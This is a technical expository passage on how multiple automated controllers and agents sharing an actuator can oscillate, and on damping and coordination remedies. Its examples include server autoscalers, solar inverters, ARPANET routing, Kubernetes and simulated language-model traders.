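The US market reached its 7% limit on four days in March 2020 but never fell as far as the 13% limit. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended, and it found no sign of a rush to sell as the market neared the 7% limit. The American limits are six percentage points apart, compared with two for the Chinese limits, which left more room to trade after the first halt.

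The most direct evidence on AI traders comes from Wang and Saxena's simulations. They measured how three language models trade, then filled a simulated market with agents that decide in the same way. All three models sold everything after a single fake headline. With 400 agents, the headline crashed the market in every run, because each agent sold its whole position in one order and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. In a separate test without a headline, 400 agents that sell when prices fall deepened a crash the size of 2010's from 9.2% to 17.3%.

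The Limit Up-Limit Down pause did not start in any of 300 runs with a fake headline, possibly because it requires 15 seconds at the edge of the band, a long time for agents that all sell at once. Automatic stops in the agents' own trading systems removed both effects. One type froze an agent's orders without waiting for the language model to respond, and another enforced a fixed limit on losses.

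Wang and Saxena looked for such controls in 15 published designs for AI trading agents. None of the papers described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model, and none of the seven designs with public code enforced a loss limit outside the model.

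## Damping an agent can apply by itself

Whoever builds one agent usually can't change the others, but can change how strongly, how often and on what evidence that agent acts. The three server agents in the earlier example each have a gain of 0.4 and act on data one step old. Their combined gain of 1.2 exceeds the limit of 1, so the swing grows by 10% a step. If each agent halves its gain, the combined gain falls to 0.6 and the system settles. Starting from 10 servers too many, the error over the next eight steps is 4, −2, −4.4, −3.2, −0.6, 1.4, 1.7 and 0.9. The swing takes about 18 steps to shrink to 1% of its starting size, compared with 10 steps for one agent alone at a gain of 0.4.

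The table applies other measures to the same three agents. Unless it states otherwise, each agent keeps its gain of 0.4.

| What all three agents do | Change in swing per step | Steps to shrink to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | ×1.10 | never |
| Divide the gain by three | ×0.63 | 10 |
| Halve the gain | ×0.77 | 18 |
| Act every second step, all together | ×0.45 | 6 |
| Act every second step, one out of step with the other two | ×0.75 | 16 |
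| Act at random, half the time | ×0.87 | 32 |
| Average the last three readings | ×1.14 | never |
| Ignore small errors | ×1.12 outside the ignored range | never |
| Let the integral correction leak away | ×1.10 | never |

### Lowering the gain and moving part of the way

If each agent divides its gain by the number of agents, the delayed overcorrection disappears. The three agents together then respond as strongly as one agent did in its own test. However, if two agents shut down and the third still divides its gain by three, it needs 27 steps to recover instead of 10.

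One agent can damp the oscillation by lowering its own gain, but only just. If one of the three agents divides its gain by three and the others leave theirs unchanged, the combined gain is 0.93 and recovery takes about 130 steps. That agent also loses influence over the lever if the agents' targets differ.

For the server agents, moving part of the way is the same as lowering the gain. It is a separate measure for a controller that calculates a level from a fixed curve, such as "at two degrees too warm, run at 40%". Suppose each unit of error calls for L units of opposing output, and each unit of output changes the measurement by X. A controller that jumps straight to the level on its curve multiplies any deviation from the resting point by −XL, so it settles only if XL is below 1. If it moves a fraction ε of the way at each step, the multiplier is 1 − ε(1 + XL), and it settles if

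ε < 2/(1 + XL)

For a given curve, smaller moves don't change the resting point. They therefore allow a steeper curve, which holds the measurement closer to its target, but the first response is slower. The method backfires when the designer chooses ε for one controller and several share the actuator. With XL = 3, a controller that moves 40% of the way (ε = 0.4) multiplies a deviation by −0.6 at each step, so the deviation dies out. Two such controllers together multiply it by −1.8, so it grows.

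### Smoothing and deadbands

An agent that averages its last few readings reacts less to noise. Averaging three independent readings cuts random error by about 42%, but it also adds delay. If the readings are one, two and three steps old, their average is one step older than the latest reading, and the combined gain must stay below 0.71 instead of 1 for the agents to settle. Two server agents with a combined gain of 0.8 therefore settle when they use raw readings but oscillate when they use averages. An engineer who mistakes the oscillation for noise may add more smoothing, which makes it worse.

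A deadband is a range of small errors to which a controller does not react. It reduces wear on the actuator by preventing responses to noise, and it can end a conflict between controllers caused by a small difference between their sensors. The two thermostats whose readings differed by 0.2 degrees could both stop adjusting once each error was inside its deadband. However, a deadband can leave an error as large as the band uncorrected.

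A deadband does not weaken the agents' reaction to errors outside it. If each of the three server agents has a deadband of one server and the system starts with 1.5 servers too many, the error reaches successive peaks of −2.1, 2.9, −4.1 and 5.8. After each peak, the agents wait while the reading is inside the band and then make two full corrections in a row. A test with smaller disturbances would have shown no oscillation.

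### Waiting and random timing

An agent can impose a dwell time on itself, without an outside arbiter like the one in the 5G experiment, by waiting until its last action shows in its data. With one step of delay, it acts every second step. If all three server agents act on the same steps, each reading includes everything they have done, so the no-delay limit of 2 on their combined gain applies. Up to four agents with a gain of 0.4 each then settle.

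If the agents act at different times, each agent's data still reflect its own last action but not always the others'. They still settle in this example because acting half as often also halves their average effect. They may respond to a new disturbance one step later. A growing delay is a larger danger. If the data become two steps old and all three agents still act together every second step, the limit on their combined gain falls back to 1, and their gain of 1.2 is again too high.

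Random timing breaks up identical moves, such as those of the two players in the number-guessing game who kept missing the target by 1. If each player moves with probability ½, each round has a 50% chance that exactly one moves and the pair hits the target.

With 17 players, moving with probability ½ almost never works, since the chance that exactly one moves is about 1 in 7,700. A probability of 1/17 raises that chance to 38%, so the right amount of randomness again depends on the number of agents. Randomness also means that sometimes no agent acts, which happens in one step out of eight if three agents each act half the time.

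### An integrator that leaks

In a leaky integrator, the accumulated correction fades at a steady rate unless a continuing error renews it. The penalty on effort had this effect on the shared lever, where the two agents' opposing efforts settled at a fixed size instead of drifting apart endlessly. A leak also corrects the hidden imbalance that a brief sensor fault can leave between two motors on one shaft, because the difference between their efforts fades instead of persisting.

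Power grids have the same problem when many generators each use integral action to restore the grid's frequency. According to *Robust Decentralized Secondary Frequency Control in Power Systems* (2017), pure integral action without communication is not robust to measurement errors. Adding a leak to the integrator makes it robust, filters noise and prevents windup. However, the frequency error disappears only as the leak shrinks towards zero, so an operator has to choose how much steady error to accept.

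If only one agent has a leak, it can also lose control of the shared actuator. For example, if agent A has a target of 22 and an ordinary integrator, while agent B has a target of 20 and a leak of 0.1, the actuator settles at 22 while B applies a constant correction of −20. A leak also doesn't help the three server agents, because with one step of delay, the growth of their oscillation depends only on their combined gain, not on how fast their corrections fade.

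### Cutting back sharply and recovering slowly

Internet senders share a link without knowing its capacity or how many others use it. Chiu and Jain (1989), in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, studied what senders can do when each receives only a single bit indicating whether the link is overloaded. They chose additive increase with multiplicative decrease, in which each sender adds a fixed amount to its rate while the link has room and multiplies its rate by a fraction when the link is overloaded.

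Suppose two senders share a link with a target total rate of 100 units. They start at 70 and 10, each adds 5 per step, and both halve their rates when the total exceeds 100. They rise to 85 and 25, then drop to 42.5 and 12.5. The increases don't change the gap between them, but each cut halves it, so it shrinks from 60 to below 2 after five cuts. The gap would never close if the decreases were also by a fixed amount, and the ratio between the rates would never change if the increases were also by a fixed factor.

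This rule prevents lasting overload and divides the link fairly, but it does so by oscillating permanently. In the example, the total eventually cycles between about 50 and 100, averaging 75% of the goal. Chiu and Jain describe a trade-off between responsiveness (the time taken to reach the goal) and smoothness (the size of the swings around it). A gentler cut gives smaller swings, but the shares take longer to even out.

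The number of users still matters, because twenty senders that each add 5 can take the total from 100 to 200 in one step. If one sender never cuts back and holds 80 units, a sender that follows the rule cycles between 10 and 20. The method suits a capacity that users should stay below, but it would be a poor way to hold an aircraft's trim, where halving the setting is as dangerous as exceeding it.

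### Finding out whether anyone else is there

For nearly all these measures, an agent needs to know the combined gain of the other agents, which it can measure with a small test move. Suppose a server agent stops its own corrections, waits until the error is close to zero and adds one server. If it is alone, the error stays at 1. If the others have a combined gain of G, they begin to remove the extra server once it appears in their data, and the successive errors are 1, 1 and 1 − G. With two other agents that each have a gain of 0.4, the errors are 1, 1 and 0.2, so G is 0.8.

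The tester then needs a rule for choosing its own gain k. A simple one is to set a ceiling below the limit of 1, say 0.8, and take half the room that the others leave:

k = (0.8 − G)/2, or zero if this is negative

If the three agents test in turn, the first finds G = 0.8 and sets its gain to zero. The second finds G = 0.4 and chooses 0.2, and the third finds G = 0.2 and chooses 0.3. After more rounds, all three gains approach 0.2, the halved gain from the start of this section. With N agents, each gain approaches 0.8/(N + 1), so the total stays below 0.8 for any N.

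The formula has the same form as the Cournot firms' best response, with gain in place of output, and it also depends on the agents taking turns. If all three agents pause to test at once, none of them makes corrections, so each detects no others and sets its gain to 0.4. Random test times make this unlikely. The test also requires the remaining agents to settle while the tester pauses. With four agents at a gain of 0.4, the other three keep oscillating, so the system is never steady enough for a test.

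An agent can mistake an ordinary disturbance for another agent. If demand for the website rises just after the test, the surplus server disappears and the tester counts another agent that doesn't exist. If demand typically changes by half a server per step, a single test measures G to within about 0.5, and the agent needs 25 tests to narrow this to 0.1. Larger test moves measure G more precisely but disturb the service more. Adding a server in some tests and removing one in others cancels out the effect of a steady trend in demand.

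Some processes return to rest by themselves, as a warm room cools, and an agent can mistake this for another controller's response. To avoid this, it has to know how the process behaves when no other controller is running. The agent can also miss a controller that is present. A controller with a deadband ignores a small test move, and one at its limit can't respond, so both appear absent until a larger disturbance makes them respond.

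### Counting reversals

An agent can detect oscillation by watching its own corrections instead of running a test. Delayed overcorrection makes the corrections reverse direction about every 2d + 1 steps, where d is the delay. In the server example, this is every three steps. The agent could halve its gain after three reversals at roughly this interval if the errors between them have not shrunk, and raise it slowly after a long quiet period.

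If all three server agents follow this rule, they halve their gains at step 8, when the error reaches −25.5. The next peaks are 10.0 and −3.8, and the oscillation dies out. The agents don't need to estimate how many of them there are, but they detect the oscillation only after it has grown to more than twice the original error. Raising the gains again eventually brings the oscillation back. If each agent adds 0.01 to its gain after every 20 quiet steps, the combined gain passes the limit again after about 280 steps.

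This rule cannot distinguish a shared oscillation from an outside rhythm of similar period. If visitors to the website arrive in waves six steps apart, the agent sees regular reversals and weakens its response when the website needs it. Pure noise also reverses an agent's corrections often, though at irregular intervals. The agent can check the cause by pausing, because a swing that the agents cause should change when one of them stops, while an outside rhythm continues. This test can mislead in a large group, because five agents at 0.4 keep oscillating after one pauses.

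The rule also misses failures without reversals. Two agents in a standoff never change direction, and the two booksellers' prices rose into the millions without reversing. Lowering the gain also wouldn't stabilise agents with opposed objectives, which need a pull towards the centre or optimistic updates.

### Voltage control by solar inverters

Solar inverters are an example of damping that engineers build in beforehand. An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the grid's alternating current. It can also raise the local voltage by supplying reactive power, or lower it by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth without delivering energy on average. Under a common standard, each inverter follows a curve that sets its reactive power according to the voltage it measures. It absorbs reactive power when the voltage is too high, and a steeper curve makes the response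 stronger.

The inverters have separate outputs, but each one also changes the voltage at its neighbours. Russell, Hamilton and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Voltage Regulation with Optimal Design of Decentralized Volt-VAr Control*, give figures for two neighbouring points on a real network. A unit of reactive power at either point changes the voltage at both by nearly the same amount, so the two inverters almost share a single actuator. From these figures, one inverter alone could have a slope of up to about 0.62. If both respond with equal slopes, each has to stay below 0.32.

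For a whole grid, engineers collect these effects in a matrix X, whose entries give the change in voltage at one point per unit of reactive power at another. If K is the diagonal matrix of slopes, one round of responses multiplies the voltage deviations by XK. The system settles if and only if every eigenvalue of XK has magnitude less than 1, which extends the condition XL < 1 to many devices.

Russell and colleagues applied the bound to data from part of a Vermont grid with 209 homes and 30 solar generators. A computer chose slopes that kept voltages as close as possible to normal while staying at least 0.1% below the bound. In a simulation of the hour with the highest demand, the voltages settled. With every slope 10% steeper, the oscillations grew until the voltages exceeded the grid's physical limits.

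In the simulation, the inverters had no deadband and unlimited reactive power. With a limit on each inverter's output, the swing would probably have stopped growing and become a limit cycle. Russell and colleagues also tried stricter bounds from earlier research. These bounds left more room for error but corrected the voltages less.

Moving part of the way removed much of this conflict. The researchers multiplied the slopes by 25 and had each inverter move 5% of the way to its curve every second. At this rate, the formula for partial moves allows slopes up to 39 times the original bound, and the system settled as the formula predicted. The voltages generally came closer to normal than under the original design, and they settled in 9.4 rounds on average instead of 389. The original design took longer because its slopes were so close to the bound that the voltage swings died out very slowly.

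### Learned controllers with a limit on slope

A neural network can learn a more flexible curve than the standard one, but ordinary training does not force its slope to stay within the bound. In *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control*, Cui, Li and Zhang (2021) trained a separate network for each inverter in a simulated grid with 33 connection points, using the voltage at that inverter's location. Without a limit on slope, the trained controllers made the voltages swing violently. The training objective penalized such swings but did not guarantee that the controllers would avoid them.

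The researchers then built each network so that its correction always had the same sign as the error and grew as the error grew, with a slope that never exceeded a set limit. Their controllers add each correction to the current output, so they have integral action. For a single device, the slope limit is 2/X, where X converts reactive power into voltage. This is the same limit that applies to the server agents when there is no delay. The constrained controllers were stable and had an average cost of 0.36 on new cases, compared with 0.44 for the best linear controllers.

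Separate limits for each device allow more freedom than one limit for all. In a small example from Cui and colleagues, a common limit would be about 2.0. Separate limits chosen to allow the widest range of slopes overall are about 7.3 for one device and 1.5 for the other. In the larger simulation, the cost was 5% lower with separate limits. But calculating them requires knowing X for the whole grid.

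Another approach requires only that the response never increases with voltage, and combines this with partial moves. Yuan, Cavraro and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Provably Stable Local Volt/Var Controllers for Efficient Network Operation*, prove that there is then exactly one resting point and that small enough steps always reach it in the usual linear model of the grid. If the response increased with voltage, an inverter could push a high voltage higher still. Their proof allows a steep curve, but only if

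ε < 2/(XL + 1)²

Here X is the largest factor by which the matrix can amplify a pattern of reactive power, and L is the steepest slope of any device. If XL = 3, the step must be below 12.5%. A controller that jumps straight to its curve needs XL below 0.41 for the same guarantee.

*Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) improves the condition to ε < 2/(1 + X²L²), which allows steps of up to 20% in the same case. The exact limit for a single device is 50%, so these guarantees are conservative. The paper also shows that one device's response may increase with voltage if others compensate, but those devices must then communicate.

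### Why the bound still needs the grid

Each inverter uses only its own voltage while it runs, but its safe slope depends on the lines, the layout of the grid and the other inverters. Cui and colleagues assume that an operator can estimate X from smart-meter data, which may arrive only once a day. Operators often reconfigure these grids, so the estimate can go out of date. A new inverter also changes the calculation for those already installed. When Russell and colleagues added an inverter to correct a low voltage, they recalculated the slopes for the whole group.

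Yuan, Feng and colleagues suggest that an operator without a model of the grid can keep reducing the step size until the controllers work well. This resembles the reversal rule, and it means the operator has to exceed the step-size bound on a live grid to find it.

*Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution* (Dong and Cui, 2026) describes how an inverter can adjust its gain using only its own voltage record. In the shortest form of the method, the inverter multiplies its voltage error before a correction by the error afterwards. A positive product means the correction was too small, so the gain tends to rise, but if the error changed sign, the product is negative and the gain falls. A separate penalty discourages large gains. The full method applies the same idea to a longer record.

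This works because, in the standard model, a unit of reactive power at inverter A changes the voltage at inverter B as much as a unit at B changes the voltage at A. Each inverter's own voltage record therefore contains the information it needs about how the others react. Dong and Cui prove that, while demand stays constant, each inverter's adjustment is exactly its part of the change that lowers the grid-wide objective fastest. In simulations of 30 days, the method cut the time voltages spent outside their limits from 20.8 minutes a day to 0.9.

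The stability proof still assumes that every gain stays within a range that depends on X. A device can find a good gain within that range by itself, but somebody has to give it the range.

An inverter can also respond to oscillation as it happens. In *Lyapunov Stability of Smart Inverters Using Linearized DistFlow Approximation*, Saha, Arnold and colleagues (2020) derive a rule by which an inverter monitors its own voltage and adapts its curve. In simulations, the rule damped oscillations caused by passing clouds and cyber-attacks.

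Some devices can damp oscillation caused by controllers they can't change. In *Adaptive Control of Distributed Energy Resources for Distribution Grid Voltage Stability* (2022), some inverters have been given settings that make the grid oscillate. Other inverters add an offset to their own voltage readings, or batteries inject power, until the voltage reaches a range where the faulty inverters' response curves are flatter. The faulty inverters then react less, and the oscillation fades. This leaves the voltage further from its target, and it works only if such a range exists.

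### Policy inertia

A single learned policy can be jittery even when no other controller is present. In *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021) describe simulated cars that keep switching between changing lanes and changing speed even though nearby traffic has barely changed. They measure the share of steps at which the action differs from the previous one.

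Chen and colleagues reduce needless switching between actions with policy inertia. With probability μ the agent repeats its last action, and otherwise it follows its ordinary policy. A second learned component sets μ from the situation and the last action, so a car can avoid needless switches and still change lanes to overtake. In four driving tasks and four Atari games, this greatly reduced switching with almost no loss of performance. Forcing μ to stay high reduced switching further but hurt performance. Penalizing switching during training worked in one driving task and backfired in another.

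Inertia helps when an agent changes its action although its situation is almost the same. In a group oscillation the situation really does change, and each agent's response may be sensible given its data. Suppose the three server agents repeat their last change with probability μ. With one step of delay, their average swing grows by a factor of

√(μ + 1.2(1 − μ))

at each step, which is above 1 for every μ below 1. At μ = 0.5, the swing grows by 5% a step instead of 10%. Two agents, which settle without inertia in 41 steps, need 87 with it.

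The effect of repeating an action depends on whether the action specifies a change or a level. Repeating a change, such as "remove two more servers", continues an old correction and adds lag. Repeating a level, such as "run 40 servers", holds that level and works like moving only part of the way to a new one, so it can reduce a group's oscillation. Chen and colleagues tested inertia on one learning agent at a time, and a value of μ that suits an agent alone may not suit it in a group.

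## Rules that everyone using the actuator must share

An agent that damps its own corrections gives more control of the actuator to agents that don't. Suppose agent A wants a lever at 22 and agent B wants it at 20. Their corrections are added together and their data are one step old, so the lever settles only if their combined gain is below 1. A's owner keeps raising A's gain to bring the lever closer to 22, and B's owner lowers B's gain so that the lever still settles.

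| A's gain | B's gain | Combined gain | Lever settles at | Steps for a swing to shrink to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 21.0 | 41 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 21.3 | 18 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 21.6 | 87 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 21.75 | 41 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 1.05 | does not settle | never |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 22.0 | 180 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | does not settle | never |

The more aggressive agent determines the outcome. Each time B lowers its gain, the lever moves towards A's target, and it stays stable only until A's owner raises A's gain again. Without using a negative gain, B can keep the lever stable only while A's gain is below 1. In the last row, B's gain is zero and the swing still grows by 5% a step. B could bring the combined gain back to 0.9 with a gain of −0.2, but it would then be pushing the lever away from its own target of 20. The lever would settle at 22.4, which is further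 from 20 than A's target is.

The swings also harm A's owner, who therefore has some reason to stop raising the gain in time. But A's owner gets the whole benefit of a higher gain, while everyone who uses the actuator shares the harm. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, apply similar reasoning to agents that draw on a common resource, such as the water in a reservoir. They argue that an organisation whose agents limit their use is soon at a disadvantage to those whose agents don't, so a shared framework has to enforce the limits. They cite simulations in which language models managed fisheries and pastures and usually depleted them quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. The incentive in those simulations is the same, although they concern depletion rather than oscillation.

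### One owner for each setting

The simplest shared rule gives each setting one owner. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, records who manages each field of a configuration. According to Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply*, a program that tries to apply a different value to a field someone else manages gets an error. The program can then force the change and become the only manager, drop the field from its own configuration, or accept the current value and share management of the field. The two coding agents that kept changing a timeout between 30 and 60 seconds would get this error even if each had fetched the latest version first, a case in which Git reports no conflict.

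Only "apply" requests produce the error, so the protection is incomplete. An ordinary update never fails because of a conflict, and the program that sends it becomes the field's new manager. The documentation also strongly recommends that controllers always force conflicts on objects they own and manage, because a controller may be unable to resolve a conflict. If two development teams each believe their controller owns the same field and follow this advice, the field alternates just as it would without the record. Field ownership therefore works best between people and controllers, or between controllers whose developers have already agreed who owns what.

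Changing the owner also takes care. Suppose a user has configured a website to run three copies of a program, then turns on an autoscaler, a controller that adjusts this number to the load. The user has to remove the number from the configuration so that the two don't conflict. But if the user removes it before the autoscaler has written its first value, Kubernetes resets the number to its default of one. To prevent this, the user can either wait for a conflict error, which shows that the autoscaler has taken over, or apply the number once more under a temporary manager's name, which keeps it in place until the autoscaler changes it.

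Ownership stops the fight by leaving only one objective in charge. Anyone else who cares about the setting has to persuade its owner.

### Priority orders and selectors

A selector lets several controllers propose a value and passes on only one. Skogestad (2026), in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, explains this with a cow barn that has one fan. Carbon dioxide should stay below 1,000 parts per million (ppm) and the temperature between 5 and 20 degrees. Each of the three limits has its own controller. The fan normally runs at 50%, and the selectors work in two stages:

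1. Take the lower of 50% and the speed that the 5-degree controller proposes.
2. Take the highest of that result and the speeds that the 20-degree and carbon dioxide controllers propose.

The last stage overrides the earlier ones, so clean air takes priority over warmth. With Skogestad's figures for 80 cows and −5 degrees outside, holding the barn at 5 degrees would require running the fan at 33%, and carbon dioxide would rise to about 1,220 ppm. The selector instead runs the fan at the 46% needed to keep carbon dioxide at 1,000 ppm, and the barn cools to 2.8 degrees.

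Only one controller drives the fan at a time, so their gains don't add up. The controllers that lose still need protection against windup.

A longer priority order can set which limit to give up first. Skogestad adds a heater to the barn and two emergency limits. If the heater is at full power and the temperature reaches 0 degrees, the fan slows down and carbon dioxide may exceed 1,000 ppm. If carbon dioxide reaches 3,000 ppm, air quality takes priority again and the barn may freeze. In simulation, with an outside temperature of −20 degrees, the barn stayed at 0 degrees with 1,492 ppm. At −40 degrees outside, it fell to −6.4 degrees with 3,000 ppm. The switches between controllers were smooth, and measurement delays of three minutes caused only minor oscillations.

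Selectors can themselves cause oscillation. Skogestad notes that noisy measurements can make a selector chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth, and that the behaviour can become chaotic for some settings. A deadband or dwell time prevents chattering, but Skogestad considers them usually unnecessary with good windup protection, citing more than 60 years of industrial use. The theory is less developed than the practice, and there are no general rules for systems with many constraints.

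### A master controller and separated time scales

In cascade control, a master controller adjusts the target of a second controller, and only the second controller drives the actuator. *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) lists cascade control among the standard elements of industrial control. Cascade control also lets a designer put all the integral action in one place, as in the solution for the two motors on one shaft.

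The master has to be slower than the controller it directs. Suppose the follower closes a fraction a of the gap to its target at each step, and the master changes that target by b times the remaining error. Let e be the error and q the target's distance from its final value:

e(t+1) = (1 − a)e(t) + aq(t)

q(t+1) = q(t) − be(t)

The eigenvalues λ of this pair satisfy

λ² − (2 − a)λ + 1 − a + ab = 0

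The eigenvalues are complex, and the pair oscillates, if b is above a/4. The swings grow if b is above 1. For a follower that closes 40% of its gap per step (a = 0.4), a master with b = 0.1 causes no swings. With b = 0.4, the swings shrink by only 13% per step.

A factor of four is enough here because the model has no delay and no further lags. *On the Dynamics of Control* (2025) warns that proving a system stable with completely separate time scales doesn't guarantee that it is stable in reality, where the separation is finite.

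This arrangement makes control slower. *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* (2024) considers a coordinator that sets a shadow price (an internal charge for using a shared resource) and leaves each subsystem to respond. The slowest subsystem determines how fast the coordinator can act. In the example above, a follower that closed only 4% of its gap per step would limit the master to b = 0.01, ten times slower than before.

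*Sensitivity-conditioning* (2021) avoids the wait by adding a term that responds to how fast the other loop is moving. In the simple model, the follower would add each change in the master's target to its own output. The eigenvalues then become 1 − a and 1 − b, so neither loop makes the other oscillate. With a and b both at 0.4, the error shrinks by 40% a step instead of 13%. However, the follower's designer has to know about the master, and the follower has to receive the master's changes at once, so the two are no longer built independently.

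Controllers of equal rank can also work at different speeds. In the engineers' forum thread *PID fighting each other*, one controller sets a pump's speed to hold a flow of 360 gallons a minute, and another opens a recirculation valve to hold a pressure of 90 psi. The pump and valve are separate actuators, but each affects both flow and pressure. One engineer advises making the less critical loop ten times slower and says this will solve the problem immediately. Another replies that tuning can't help because the two targets conflict, and suggests a compromise between them or a selector.

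Which engineer is right depends on whether any combination of pump speed and valve opening meets both targets. If one does, slowing a loop lets the controllers reach it without working against each other. If none does, they will keep working against each other, only more slowly. On the lever with targets of 22 and 20, making B ten times slower than A would bring the combined gain close to A's alone, but the two contributions would still drift apart.

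### Waiting before a reversal

The Kubernetes autoscaler treats increases and decreases differently. According to Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, every 15 seconds it multiplies the current number of copies by the ratio of the measured load to the target load and rounds up. It does nothing if the ratio is within 10% of 1. By default it acts on an increase at once, but for a decrease it uses the highest number it has calculated in the last five minutes.

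If the calculation alternates between 10 and 6 copies every minute, the website keeps running 10. If it falls to 6 and stays there, the website drops to 6 copies five minutes later. The drawback is that a single reading that doubles the number from 10 to 20 leaves 10 extra copies idle for about five minutes, even if the peak lasted 15 seconds.

The window works because too many copies do less harm than too few, so everyone can agree on the safe direction. It would not suit an aircraft's trim or a shared price, which have no such safe direction. The window also has to be longer than the period of the oscillation it is meant to suppress, or each peak will leave the window before the next one arrives.

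When several measures, such as processor load and memory use, produce different replica counts, the autoscaler uses the largest, so it is also a selector. Kubernetes' *KEP-853*, a design proposal for these settings, includes an option to turn off decreases so that a separate process can control them. This divides ownership by direction of change rather than by setting.

Another of the autoscaler's rules deals with loop delay. A new copy takes time to start, and the measured load stays too high until it does. When processor load would otherwise lead the autoscaler to add more copies, it counts those still starting as idle. If ten copies run at twice the target load and ten more are starting, the average is on target, so the autoscaler adds no more.

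Several agents could use the same method if they shared a record of changes that have not yet taken effect. Each would subtract these pending changes from its error, and the delay would in effect disappear. The three server agents, with a combined gain of 1.2, would then be well below the no-delay limit of 2. An error of 10 would become −2, then 0.4, then −0.08 in three steps. An agent can record its own pending changes, but it can't see the others' unless everyone reports them.

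### How an arbiter can fail

An arbiter adds its own decision time to the loop delay. If it takes one more step to approve each change, the limit on the server agents' combined gain falls from 1 to 0.62, and two agents with a combined gain of 0.8 no longer settle.

Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, proposes a design for large organisations in which no agent can act without a permit from a central policy engine. The design allows 500 milliseconds for a permit, but its targets are 200 milliseconds for high-frequency finance, 100 for real-time healthcare and 50 for process industry, so the central check is too slow for all three. Goujon would therefore approve whole classes of action in advance and check them locally. This saves time, but the local check can't account for other agents' most recent actions unless it receives that information.

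An arbiter can also run out of capacity. If it handles one proposal at a time and each takes half a second, it can decide two per second. Twenty agents that each propose a change every five seconds send it four per second, so the queue and the delay both grow.

When every change passes through one arbiter, its failure affects everyone who uses the actuator. If the arbiter stops, the system may block all changes, which leaves nobody able to respond to an emergency, or let them all through, in which case the oscillation that the arbiter was preventing can return. Goujon acknowledges that whoever compromises the decision-making agent can authorise anything, and that a policy engine given false data will reliably return a false verdict.

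Even an arbiter that works perfectly can block improvements if it judges one variable at a time. Suppose a website has 10 servers and 10 database connections, and each server needs one connection. A working pair is worth 5, and each server or connection costs 2. Adding either one alone loses 2, so an arbiter that admits only improvements rejects both changes. Adding the two together gains 1. The 5G arbiter kept its two agents stuck in a similar way, since a larger quota first needed a larger cap.

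The barn has the same problem. When it is −5 degrees outside, no fan speed gives both 5 degrees and 1,000 ppm, so an arbiter that checked only the fan would classify the limits as incompatible. With the fan and the heater both at about 46%, the barn meets both limits. Skogestad warns that selector schemes can produce such apparent conflicts because they pair each constraint with a single input, and says that a controller that handles several variables together could avoid them.

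The computation needed to consider combinations of changes grows quickly. If each of 20 settings can go up, go down or stay where it is, there are 40 ways to change one setting, 760 ways to change two, and about 3.5 billion combinations in total. A practical compromise is to let agents propose a few linked changes as a bundle, which the arbiter accepts or rejects as a whole.

### How the ARPANET damped its routing

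A shared rule damped an oscillation in the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet. Its switches chose routes independently, but all responded to the same reported link metrics. Khanna and Zinky describe what went wrong and how they changed the metric in *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric* (1989).

From May 1979, each switch measured the delay on its outgoing links, averaged it over ten seconds and reported the average to the whole network. Every switch then sent its traffic along the route with the lowest total reported delay. This worked well in light traffic, when delay hardly depends on how many packets use a link. In heavy traffic, the measured delay was a poor predictor of the delay after all the switches had reacted to it.

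Khanna and Zinky illustrate this with two regions joined by two equal links. If most traffic uses link A, the reported delay on A is long. All the switches recalculate their routes at almost the same time and move the traffic to link B. Ten seconds later, the reported delay is long on B and short on A, so the switches move the traffic back. At any moment, half the capacity between the regions is idle while the other half is overloaded. The large changes in reported delay also triggered more update messages, which used up capacity and processing time.

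The reaction was so strong because link costs covered such a wide range. A busy link could have 20 times the cost of an idle one of the same speed. In a network with both slow and fast lines, a busy slow line could have 127 times the cost of an idle fast one, so a path of 127 links could appear better than a direct connection. Yet on average, a link lost all its traffic once its cost equaled that of four ordinary links.

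In Khanna and Zinky's model of the old metric under heavy load, a link's cost converged if it started close to equilibrium. If it started further away, the link ended up swinging between overload and idleness. A network could therefore run steadily until a large enough disturbance started the swings.

In July 1987 the engineers changed only the reported cost and left the method of choosing routes alone. For a standard line of 56 kilobits per second on land, the new rules were:

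- **Bounds:** the cost stays between 30 and 90 units, so a busy link never looks worse than three idle ones.
- **No reaction to light traffic:** the cost stays at its minimum until the link is half full.
- **Averaging:** each new estimate of how full the link is counts for half, and the previous average for the other half.
- **Maximum change:** the cost can move by only a little more than half an idle link's cost per update.
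- **Minimum change:** the link doesn't report changes of less than nearly half an idle link's cost.
- **Gradual return:** a link that comes back into service starts at its highest cost, so traffic returns to it in stages.

These rules reduced the gain. If a link's normal traffic would fill 75% of its capacity, the old metric assigned it a cost of four links, which diverted over 90% of the traffic. The new metric assigned it a cost of two links, which diverted less than 30%. The engineers also made the largest permitted fall in cost one unit smaller than the largest permitted rise, so the costs of similar links gradually moved apart. Fewer routes then had exactly equal costs, so a tiny change in cost was less likely to move them all at once.

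| Peak hours | May 1987 | August 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic between switches (kbit/s) | 366 | 414 |
| Round-trip delay (ms) | 635 | 339 |
| Routing updates per line per second | 2.04 | 1.74 |
| Links used per message | 4.91 | 3.70 |
| Fewest links possible per message | 3.97 | 3.24 |

The delay nearly halved although traffic grew by 13%, and far fewer packets were lost to congestion. This is a comparison of two months, not a controlled experiment, and the shortest possible paths were 18% shorter in August for reasons unrelated to the metric. But cutting May's delay by 18% would only bring it down to about 520 milliseconds, so shorter paths leave most of the improvement unexplained. Khanna and Zinky attribute it to steadier routing.

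After the revision, routing costs could still oscillate around the equilibrium, but the limit on each change kept the swings small and the averaging slowed them. Packets were no longer guaranteed to take the route with the shortest measured delay. The method worked best with many small flows, because a single large flow still had to take one path or the other.

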